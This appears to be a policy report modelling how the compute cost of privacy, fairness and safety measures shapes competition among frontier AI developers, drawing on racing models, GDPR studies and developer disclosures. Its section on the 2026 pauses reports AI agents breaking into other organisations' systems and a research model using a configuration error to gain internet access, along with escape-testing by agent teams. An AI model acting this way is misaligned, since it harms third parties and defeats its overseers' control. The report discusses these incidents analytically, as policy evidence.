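Whether developers adopt the measure depends on the size of its overhead. Below about 39%, each developer adopts it even when its rival doesn't, because the better chance that the prize survives outweighs the ground it loses. Above about 43%, both skip it. Between those values, each developer does best by copying the other, so the result depends on what each expects the other to do. A shared danger therefore doesn't always lead to a race to the bottom, because a developer can gain by adopting a low-overhead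 measure alone.

### When every developer has to pay

A law that made both developers adopt the measure would solve their problem. Both would lose the same fraction of their performance, so each would still have a 50% chance of winning. A 10% overhead would delay the frontier by 22 days if compute grows fivefold a year. The delay would happen only once, because compute would grow at the same rate afterwards.

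It is harder to say what a common overhead does to the risk of a disaster that the measure wasn't designed to prevent. Jensen and colleagues give one answer. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between safety and performance:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. A and B are constants, α and β set how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a developer multiplies all its compute by c, its safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, doubling all compute multiplies safety by 0.71 when θ is 2 and by 1.19 when θ is 0.5.

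Developers buy less compute when the price rises. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues found that more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α ÷ β, which means that safety gets worse when developers scale everything up. They tested this by solving the model for many sets of values and don't claim to have proved it mathematically.

A compulsory overhead on all of a developer's compute has the same effect as a price rise, so a 10% overhead makes each useful unit of compute cost 10% more. A strict privacy rule could therefore make a catastrophe less likely if θ was high enough, even if the rule had nothing to do with catastrophes. If θ was low, the rule would make a catastrophe more likely.

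Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that the effect can go either way, but for a different reason. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, explains that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can spend more on safety as well as on capability. A compulsory overhead takes resources away, so by the same logic it should delay AGI in any market, but raise the risk when there are few firms and lower it when there are many.

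In Gan's model, an overhead that applies to every lab might have no effect. Each lab puts 50% of its compute into research and 5% into safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. Revenue from those customers doesn't count in the lab's payoff. With a 10% overhead on research, every lab could raise its research share to 55%, take the extra compute from customers, and go as fast as before. Labs could do this until the overhead reached 90%, which would leave no compute for customers. A real developer that needs revenue would be hurt much more by this, so the model probably overstates how easily labs could absorb the overhead.

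Gan calculated that if a rule forced every lab to raise the share it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the labs did not respond by moving more compute into research, from 50% to 75%.

### More developers and closer races

Adding developers usually makes the race more dangerous in these models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts a larger share of those resources into speed. Above the critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains, in the UChicago Harris account, that a firm would suffer a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

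Gan puts numbers on the effect for labs passing through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the total risk of catastrophe over the period, before a lab will accept the delay:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which makes later profits worth less. κ is how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is multiplied by N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If the labs acted as one, the hurdle would be 0.25% a month.

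| Labs | Compute spent on research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures describe a scenario rather than a forecast. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would spend exactly half their compute on research. At a starting probability of 25%, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and on average the contest for the prize accounts for less than half of the gap.

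The same contest gives a rough estimate of how an overhead affects a lab that bears it alone. Three evenly matched labs each have a 33.3% chance of the prize. At fourfold annual growth in compute, a 10% overhead makes one of them 25 days late and lowers its chance to 32.0%. An overhead of 100% lowers it to 24.2%, and one of 300% to 16.9%. Measures with small overheads barely change a lab's chance, while private training from scratch would be a serious handicap even if more compute could restore the model's performance.

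The effect also depends on which developer pays. In Jensen and colleagues' model, making compute cheap enough for one developer makes disaster almost impossible, since that developer no longer has to worry about rivals and can spend heavily on safety, but a small subsidy can raise the risk. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* adds that safety can be especially bad when one developer has only a slight lead, because those behind may trade safety for a chance to catch up. A privacy law that bound only the leader could therefore make the race closer and disaster more likely. The same summary suggests that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than general price changes.

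### Holding back together

Developers can sometimes slow down without a law requiring it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

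Let a be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, b the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, and v the speed of safety research relative to the fastest possible development. Two cutoffs determine what happens:

lower cutoff = (1 − v) × (a − b)

upper cutoff = (1 − v) × a

The firms compare these cutoffs with the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous racing is. Below the lower cutoff, the firms won't keep pace with safety permanently, and racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone). Above the upper cutoff, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and racing isn't. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria.

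With a = 2, b = 1 and v = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. Fudenberg and Koh consider an effective hazard of 0.9, which lies between them. If the leader expects its rival to race no matter what, racing is slightly better than waiting, earning 0.3448 per unit of the leader's starting profit against 0.3396. If it expects the rival to slow down after catching up, waiting is better. Faster safety research helps by lowering the cutoffs, which fall to 0.1 and 0.2 at v = 0.9.

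Secrecy makes this kind of restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that develops a model internally can build a larger lead before its rival finds out and responds. Fudenberg and Koh found that in the middle range, pacing can last only if the delay before the rival finds out is short enough. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work that also favours openness about capabilities, except in very fierce races where cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

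Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a firm that credibly commits to safer development can lead its rivals to slow down, leaving all of them better off. Gan found a more limited effect. In his calculation, if one of three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Gan also found that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out.

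All these forms of restraint depend on a danger that both sides fear. If a developer's privacy breach doesn't hurt its rivals, the shared hazard from breaches is close to zero, which is below Fudenberg and Koh's lower cutoff. In that case, mutual fear won't lead developers to hold back for the sake of privacy.

### Competition that rewards safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that competition can increase safety spending. The model has one AI provider and several businesses that use its system to cut their costs, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The system sometimes causes accidents, such as giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. These accidents damage the business's reputation or lead to fines, and the business can reduce accidents by collecting more data for safety training.

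Fewer accidents mean lower costs, so the safer business can sell more and take sales from the others. It counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they only move from one business to another. The ratio of the business's gain from a cost reduction to the industry's gain is:

(2 + γ × (m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ)

Here m is the number of businesses and γ, between 0 and 1, is how easily customers can switch between their products. At γ = 0.5, the ratio is 1.33 for two businesses and 2.33 for five. If accidents fall in proportion to the amount of safety data, each business collects 15% more data than would maximise joint profits when there are two businesses, and 53% more when there are five.

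Adding competitors doesn't always increase safety. In a market with five businesses, each sells less than it would in a market with two, so it has less to gain from preventing accidents. At the same γ, each aims for about 17% less safety data. Competition raises investment above what the industry would choose together, but adding competitors can still reduce the amount invested.

This result comes from the same incentive as in the racing models, where a company also gains by taking business from rivals. Arriving first wins business in a race, so protective measures hurt a company by slowing it down, whereas preventing accidents helps a company in Tsoy's market by lowering its costs. The result depends on the assumption that a company pays for its own accidents. If each accident raised every competitor's costs equally, preventing one would help rivals just as much and give no competitive advantage.

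Two other assumptions in Tsoy's model favour safety. Extra safety training never makes the system less useful, so it costs the business money without making its product worse, unlike DP training or the safety training that Huang and colleagues tested. The analysis also leaves out catastrophic risks.

Frontier developers are in the provider's position, and their incentives are weaker. Every business benefits when the provider makes its system safer, but each bargains over its own fee, so the provider receives only part of the value it creates. Tsoy found that the provider may therefore invest too little in safety. The businesses together might be willing to pay for more safety, but they have no way to do so through separate bargaining.

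Making the provider liable for accidents doesn't necessarily increase safety investment. If the law only moves existing liability from the businesses to the provider, the provider raises its fees and nobody changes their safety investment. New liability makes accidents more expensive, which encourages investment, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which discourages it. Overall, investment increases when training can prevent most of the harm. Tsoy expects similar results with several providers if switching between them is costly, though open models that businesses can run themselves would generally lead to less safety work.

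### When the harm falls on users or third parties

Suppose the harm in the two-developer example isn't shared. The measure now protects privacy, cutting the chance of a serious breach from 10% to 2%, and a breach doesn't affect the rival. It costs the developer money in fines, compensation and lost customers, which the table gives as a percentage of the prize.

| Overhead | Chance of winning if only this developer pays | Cost of a breach at which the measure pays | Or the extra appeal to customers it needs |
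|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.9% | 1.6% of the prize | 0.5% |
| 10% | 48.8% | 15% | 4.9% |
| 100% | 41.4% | 107% | 41% |
| 300% | 33.3% | 208% | 100% |

The third column divides the lost chance of winning by 8%, the reduction in the chance of a breach. The last column gives the advantage in appeal that would restore the developer's chance of winning to 50% if breaches cost it nothing. Unlike in the shared-disaster example, the developer's best choice doesn't depend on what its rival does. A small fine or a slight preference among customers is enough to make the measure worthwhile for the developer at an overhead of 1%, but probably not at 300%.

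The developer's incentive also depends on how much of the damage it pays for. Suppose a breach does damage equal to the whole prize. If the developer pays for all of it, the measure is worth adopting up to an overhead of about 91%, compared with 39% for a developer acting alone against the shared disaster, where it counted only its own half of the lost prize. If the developer pays for only a tenth of the damage, the limit falls to about 7%. If it pays for none and customers don't care, it never adopts the measure.

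Harm to outsiders can give a developer a stronger reason to act than a shared catastrophe, or no reason at all, depending on whether the developer bears the cost. A developer that might destroy its own business along with everyone else's has some reason to be careful, while one that can leak strangers' addresses without consequence does not. In *The Suicide Region*, a preprint on the race between the United States and China, Tan argues that a catastrophe that hits all racers equally does not affect any racer's decision, so only a cost that falls on a racer individually, such as liability, can stop that racer.

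Customers can reward a developer for privacy and fairness measures that protect them. Users can leave if they fear that a chatbot will leak their conversations. Businesses can refuse to buy a hiring tool that might get them sued, and they have experts who can ask for evidence. But people whose details appear in the training data, and job applicants whom the hiring tool rejects, may never use the product. They can't switch to a safer rival, so only the law or public pressure can make the developer take their losses into account.

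The most expensive privacy measure, differentially private (DP) training from scratch, mostly protects strangers whose details are in the pretraining data, and they have the least influence over developers. DP fine-tuning and confidential computing protect paying customers, so a developer that follows demand alone would probably choose those two cheaper measures. Fairness has a similar problem, though a business that uses a biased tool may have legal reasons to demand a better one.

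Customer demand can reward privacy and fairness measures only if customers can tell which developers have taken them. Two chatbots can look identical even when only one developer has filtered its data well. Without an audit or a published guarantee, the careful developer bears the extra compute cost but gets the same price as its careless rival.

A data leak at one company may send its customers to rivals, which strengthens its incentive to prevent leaks. But if the leak makes people distrust all chatbots, or leads to new rules for the whole industry, rivals bear part of the harm and the incentive weakens.

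### When a model can leave the overhead out

Ignoring an overhead of 1% or 2% makes little difference to a model of competition. If compute grows fivefold a year, these overheads cause delays of two and four days, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the models. A larger overhead can also be left out when it is the same percentage for every developer and the only question is who wins, because their chances depend on relative performance, which doesn't change. And when an economist sets a model's starting values from developers' actual spending or speed, those values already include their current overhead, so adding it would count it twice.

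Leaving out the compute cost of privacy and fairness measures is misleading when the overhead is large and not all rivals bear it. An economist who assumed that two labs were level would miss a gap of five to six months if only one had a 100% overhead. Fixed costs can also put some developers at a disadvantage, even when the law treats everyone alike. For example, labelling answers for bias takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. If this drives small developers out, it reduces the number of rivals, which matters a lot in Gan's results and those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

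Even when every developer bears the overhead, it also matters for estimating how fast the whole industry moves or how much it spends on safety. A developer with a fixed budget may take the compute for privacy from its safety research, and a model that omits the overhead can't represent that choice.

When an economist does include it, it shouldn't go under safety. In Jensen and colleagues' model, every unit of safety compute lowers the chance of disaster, so counting DP training there would make a catastrophe look less likely just because a model kept people's addresses private. A better payoff would keep the two apart:

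payoff = (chance of no disaster × chance of winning × prize) − (chance of a breach × cost to the developer) − cost of all compute

In this model, privacy measures either raise a developer's compute costs or leave less compute for winning, and their only benefit is a lower expected loss from breaches. For fairness measures, the expected loss would instead depend on the chance and cost of a successful discrimination claim. A developer that expects to pay nothing for a breach has no reason in this model to use any compute to prevent one.

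## What firms have done when protections cost them

In formal models, companies may skip an expensive protection when their rivals do. The best-studied real-world case is the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018 and applies to any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. Since 2025, frontier AI developers have faced similar choices about privacy, fairness and safety.

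### Less data and less computing

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, studied a large cloud provider's monthly records on tens of thousands of firms from 2015 to 2021. They compared firms that operated only in the EU with similar US firms in the same industries, before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Two years later, the EU firms had reduced their data storage by 25.7% and their computing by 15.4% relative to the US firms.

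Counting extra compute would therefore have made this privacy law look like a saving. Firms use data and computing together, so a firm that holds less data has less to process. Firms also find it hard to replace one with the other, with Demirer and colleagues estimating an elasticity of substitution between 0.32 and 0.44. At 0.4, a 22% rise in the price of data leads a firm to use only about 8% more computing per unit of data.

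The firms' choices imply that the GDPR raised the cost of using data by an average of 22.4%, on top of what they paid for storage. Total costs rose only slightly because data was a small part of firms' spending.

| | Software | Services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the cost of data | 28.1% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| Rise in the cost of data and computing together | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Data and computing as a share of all costs | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
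| Rise in production costs | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

Multiplying the second row by the third gives roughly the fourth. The increases totaled about €18.1 billion a year across the EU. The estimates assume that EU and US firms would otherwise have changed in the same way. About 15% of the estimates for individual firms were negative, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to noise.

Some ways of complying with the GDPR take a great deal of extra computing. Shah, Banakar and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the Impact of GDPR on Storage Systems*, modified the Redis database to comply. Under a strict reading of the law, which included logging every user request as it happened, the database handled only a twentieth as many requests, so a company would need about twenty times as many machines to make up for this. But Shah and colleagues point out that the GDPR allows degrees of compliance, so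 a company can choose a much cheaper version. Developers have a similar choice when they set the privacy budget in differentially private training.

### Fixed costs and small firms

Some compliance costs grow with the amount of data a firm holds, such as answering requests to delete records or the expected penalty for a breach. Others, such as hiring a data protection officer or getting legal advice, are much the same whatever the firm's size, so they take a larger share of a small firm's budget. Demirer and colleagues left these fixed costs out of their estimates, but still estimated that the costs that grow with data rose by 28.6% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest.

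Firms may withdraw a product, or never release it, when protections cost more than it earns. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Over a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new apps appeared afterwards fell by 47.2%.

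Suppose an app costs €10,000 to build and its developer expects it to earn €12,000. If compliance adds €1,500 and limits on advertising data cut revenue by €1,000, the developer expects the app to cost €11,500 and earn €11,000, and doesn't build it. A developer who expects to earn €1 million still builds the app. But developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so some of the lost apps would have done well. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

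In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These figures may be low, because the survey reached only developers still in business. On the other hand, the law covered any app with users in the EU, wherever its developer was, so Janßen and colleagues had no clean group of unaffected apps for comparison, and some of the fall could have other causes.

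The law also helped the largest companies, at least for a time. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services, visiting each site repeatedly during 2018 while appearing to be a user in France. One week after the law took effect, the sites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

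By the end of 2018, the websites were using as many suppliers as before. Johnson and colleagues think one reason may be that websites came to expect less enforcement. In their model, a website weighs the value of a supplier against an expected fine:

expected fine = chance of a penalty × 4% × revenue

A website that sees a 5% chance of a penalty equal to 4% of its revenue expects to lose 0.2% of its revenue. If regulators do nothing and the website lowers its estimate to 1%, the expected loss falls to 0.04%. Regulators fined no websites over their suppliers in 2018. In a later draft, Johnson and colleagues found that the effects lasted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely.

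### What carries over to frontier developers

Fixed compliance costs matter little to a company the size of a frontier developer. Surveys that Demirer and colleagues cite put the cost of GDPR compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms and up to $70 million for large ones. $70 million is less than 1% of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026, but it could stop a start-up from entering the market. A privacy law could therefore reduce the number of frontier developers, and in the racing models that number affects the risk of catastrophe.

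The percentages do not carry over directly to frontier developers. Demirer and colleagues left out multinationals, which they expect to be affected less than average. The firms in their study mostly handled their own business data, whereas frontier developers pretrain on text from the web. A web page that mentions a person raises different legal questions from a customer's file. Many app developers left the market, but a company that has spent billions on chips is unlikely to do so.

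Two findings probably do apply to AI developers. Companies can't easily replace lost data with computing, which is consistent with the limits on DP training described earlier. Companies also respond to the penalty they expect, which may be much lower than the legal penalty. An AI developer that voluntarily promises a protection, with no outside check, has even less reason than those websites to keep paying for it.

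### DP and customer conversations

The largest DP training run that a frontier developer has documented in detail produced Google's VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters. Google also uses DP to train the models that suggest the next word on its phone keyboard, which have only a few million parameters. The system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 include no DP guarantee, though OpenAI reports in its card that it filters its data to reduce personal information. At the prices used earlier, VaultGemma's final run would have cost less than 5% of the estimate for GPT-4's, so it provides little evidence of what developers would pay for DP at the frontier.

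Developers have meanwhile made more use of their customers' conversations. Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train its models on consumers' chats by default. It then asked users of its free and paid consumer plans to choose whether to allow this, with permission switched on by default. Anthropic keeps the conversations of those who agree for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who refuse. OpenAI already trained on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opted out.

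Both companies exclude business customers' data by default. This fits the argument that buyers with lawyers and large contracts get protection that ordinary users don't.

Leaving users' conversations out of training, the protection Anthropic gave up, had saved compute but deprived the company of data. Conversations show where a model fails real users, and a developer can't get the same information by running more chips. Anthropic said the data would help it build better models and detect misuse. It did not say that competition drove the change, though rivals that already used such data had an advantage.

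Fine-tuning with differential privacy was a possible compromise that would have added little compute. Anthropic instead described automated tools that filter or obscure sensitive data. That choice suggests that quality, engineering effort or both mattered more than compute, although Anthropic has not published a comparison.

### Fairness after the "woke AI" order

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and described diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI. The order binds agencies, so developers can ignore it if they are willing to lose federal sales. It also calls for contracts that make a vendor pay to remove its model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the rules.

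Developers' public documents show that they added fairness tests after the order. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of political bias with about 500 prompts. In November, Anthropic published one with 1,350 pairs of prompts, which compares a model's answers to the same request made from opposing political positions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from the same month, reported political even-handedness alongside BBQ, an older test of social stereotypes.

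Given the timing, both companies may have been responding to the order, but they had other reasons to want users across the political spectrum to trust their models. The published tests don't show that other fairness work continued at the same level, because a company could drop a bias project without anyone outside noticing.

Compute can't have been an important consideration. Anthropic's test has 2,700 prompts, and even the far longer BBQ costs only about $200 to run on a mid-sized model. The commercial and legal risks attached to different kinds of unfairness did change. A lost federal contract could cost far more than the tests, and the order gives developers a reason to define fairness as political balance and to say less about unequal treatment by race or sex.

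### Safety promises with exceptions for rivals

Developers' safety rules also account for competition. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company will manage risks as its models become more capable, and most of their commitments are voluntary. The report dropped bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

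Under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

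In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, the company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

These clauses are good evidence that rivals' behaviour affects how much protection a developer will promise, but weak evidence about what the developer actually does, because a company can loosen a promise and never use the exception. A reasonable argument for such exceptions is that if a careful developer stops while a careless one continues, the danger remains and the careful developer loses its influence. But each developer judges for itself whether a rival is careless, and has a stake in the answer.

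### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both later slowed down without waiting for their rivals. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and at the end of that month Anthropic wrote that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

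OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

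On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better secure the model's weights (its parameters) and improve alignment. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

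The delay formula from the racing discussion can run backwards to compare these pauses with compute overheads:

equivalent overhead = g^(delay in years) − 1

If compute grows fivefold a year, a six-week delay (0.115 years) is equivalent to a compute overhead of 5^0.115 − 1, or about 20%.

| Pause | Length | Equivalent compute overhead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, part of its reinforcement learning, summer | 2 weeks | 6% |
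| OpenAI, most capable models, September | 11 days | 5% |
| Anthropic, next pretraining run, from November | at least 6 weeks | 20% or more |

The percentages assume that all progress stopped during each pause, so the true figures are lower. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time. Anthropic still accepted a delay that may be several times the 12 days calculated earlier for fifty rounds of bias training.

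Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Outsiders can't easily check how large that disadvantage was. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date. Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, as a risk to investors. The company released new models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November, so the delay did not stop it from selling its latest products.

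The shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's announcement. Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that investors did not see the delay as a cost, but acknowledges that index funds had to buy the shares that day, which may explain part of the rise. False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so Anthropic probably did move the date. It is harder to tell how much it gave up by doing so.

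Looking at Anthropic's wider record, the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. Amodei wants a law that would bind every developer, as the common rule does in models of AI racing. Among other measures, the law would block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

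### Which cost mattered

Companies can give up or weaken a protection because of its compute, but the cases above mostly turned on other costs.

| Decision | Extra compute for the more protective choice | Probable main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Websites dropped suppliers, then took them back | almost none | legal risk, then lost services |
| Anthropic began training on consumers' chats | none | lost data |
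| Developers published tests of political bias | almost none | lost federal sales |
| OpenAI and Anthropic added exceptions for rivals | not the issue | delay |
| OpenAI and Anthropic paused training | small | delay |
| Frontier developers have not disclosed DP training of their main models | very large | compute, lost performance and lack of data |

The exceptions and the pauses are conflicting evidence on whether competition makes developers skip protections. The pauses followed security failures or growing public pressure, and the dangers could hurt the developers themselves. A company whose agents break into other companies faces lawsuits and regulation, and may lose customers. Privacy and fairness failures usually bring less of this pressure, so a developer's willingness to pause over runaway agents doesn't show that it would accept a similar delay to protect strangers' addresses.

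The last row is the only case where compute could plausibly have been the deciding factor, and even there, weaker models and a shortage of data are other possible reasons. A developer with 26 times the compute would still face both problems. If compute were the main obstacle, developers would probably use DP widely in fine-tuning, where it adds little compute. Few have disclosed doing so for their main models. One possible reason is that in the preference training described earlier, the private model was only a little better than guessing at ε = 16.

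## Counting privacy and fairness in safety budgets

A safety budget is the share of resources a developer sets aside to prevent harm from its AI systems. The debate about how large it should be centers on two figures, a third of research spending and a fifth of compute. Neither figure came with a rule on whether privacy and fairness work counts toward it.

### What developers measure and publish

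A developer can measure the budget in compute, staff or money, and the same work can look large in one unit and tiny in another. Labelling answers for bias takes many hours of people's time and little compute, while training with differential privacy (DP) takes a lot of compute. The size of a safety share also depends on which total it is taken from. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.9 billion on R&D and internal use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A 10% safety share would be about $900 million of all that spending, or at least $590 million of the R&D and internal portion.

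Developers publish little in any of these units. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things outsiders should be able to track, and the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor it. Soni reports that 6% of research compute went to safety in a sample week, and gives a figure of 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Business Today notes that Anthropic acknowledges laboratories have no standard method for these measurements, so a rival's 6% could measure something different. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose spending on safety research, though the company told investors that this research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people.

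None of these figures separates privacy or fairness from other work. Only one staff figure mentions privacy, and it also covers security and reliability. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to "security, reliability, and privacy" in spring 2026. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer.

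Some of the 150 people kept the service from crashing and some did work that makes it harder to steal a dangerous model, so it would be wrong to count either all or none of them as safety staff. Some of the work can't be divided between safety and privacy. For example, Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, which protects the public from a stolen model and customers from snooping.

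Anthropic's research categories also overlap. When the company had Claude train other models to behave better, privacy violation was one of the ten categories of alignment failure. Anthropic's 6% may therefore include some privacy work.

### A third of the budget and a fifth of the compute

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on a list of research problems and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use", a share it describes as comparable to spending on capabilities. The listed problems include testing whether models are aligned and defending against AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks. "Ethical use" is broad enough to cover privacy and fairness, so a company could read the one-third as covering those as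 well as safety.

No frontier developer has published figures showing that it meets this target. Anthropic's 6% is the closest comparison, but it covers only one week of compute and excludes salaries. Six percent of the $5.9 billion above would be about $350 million, and a third would be nearly $2 billion.

OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years. Ten months later the team no longer existed. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune, reports that about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI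 did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

The wording would have made the promise hard to enforce anyway. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first and most of it at the end. The 20% also applied only to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI's compute grew fourfold a year, that amount would have been 5% of its total after one year and just over 1% after two.

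OpenAI later described the promise as 20% of its compute for AI safety, without reserving it for that team. Under that wording, a project to stop ChatGPT leaking personal details could arguably count towards a pledge OpenAI had announced as a way to control superintelligence.

Proposals from 2026 tend to require minimum shares of compute. The AI Futures Project, for example, proposes minimum shares for customers and for transparent safety research, along with a monthly limit on risk.

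### Buying the most protection at a limited cost

People who work on AI safety also use "safety budget" to mean how much usefulness a developer will give up to be safer. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, describes this tradeoff in its essay *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In its model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness and picks the measures that give the most safety for the usefulness lost. Someone who wants more safety can therefore make the measures reduce usefulness less or persuade the developer to give up more.

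Suppose a developer will give up 10 units of compute and has three measures to choose from. The harm figures are invented.

| Measure | Compute | Harm avoided | Harm avoided per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 12, loss of control | 3 |
| Privacy measure | 6 | 12, leaks of personal data | 2 |
| Extra tests for dangerous behaviour | 6 | 6, loss of control | 1 |

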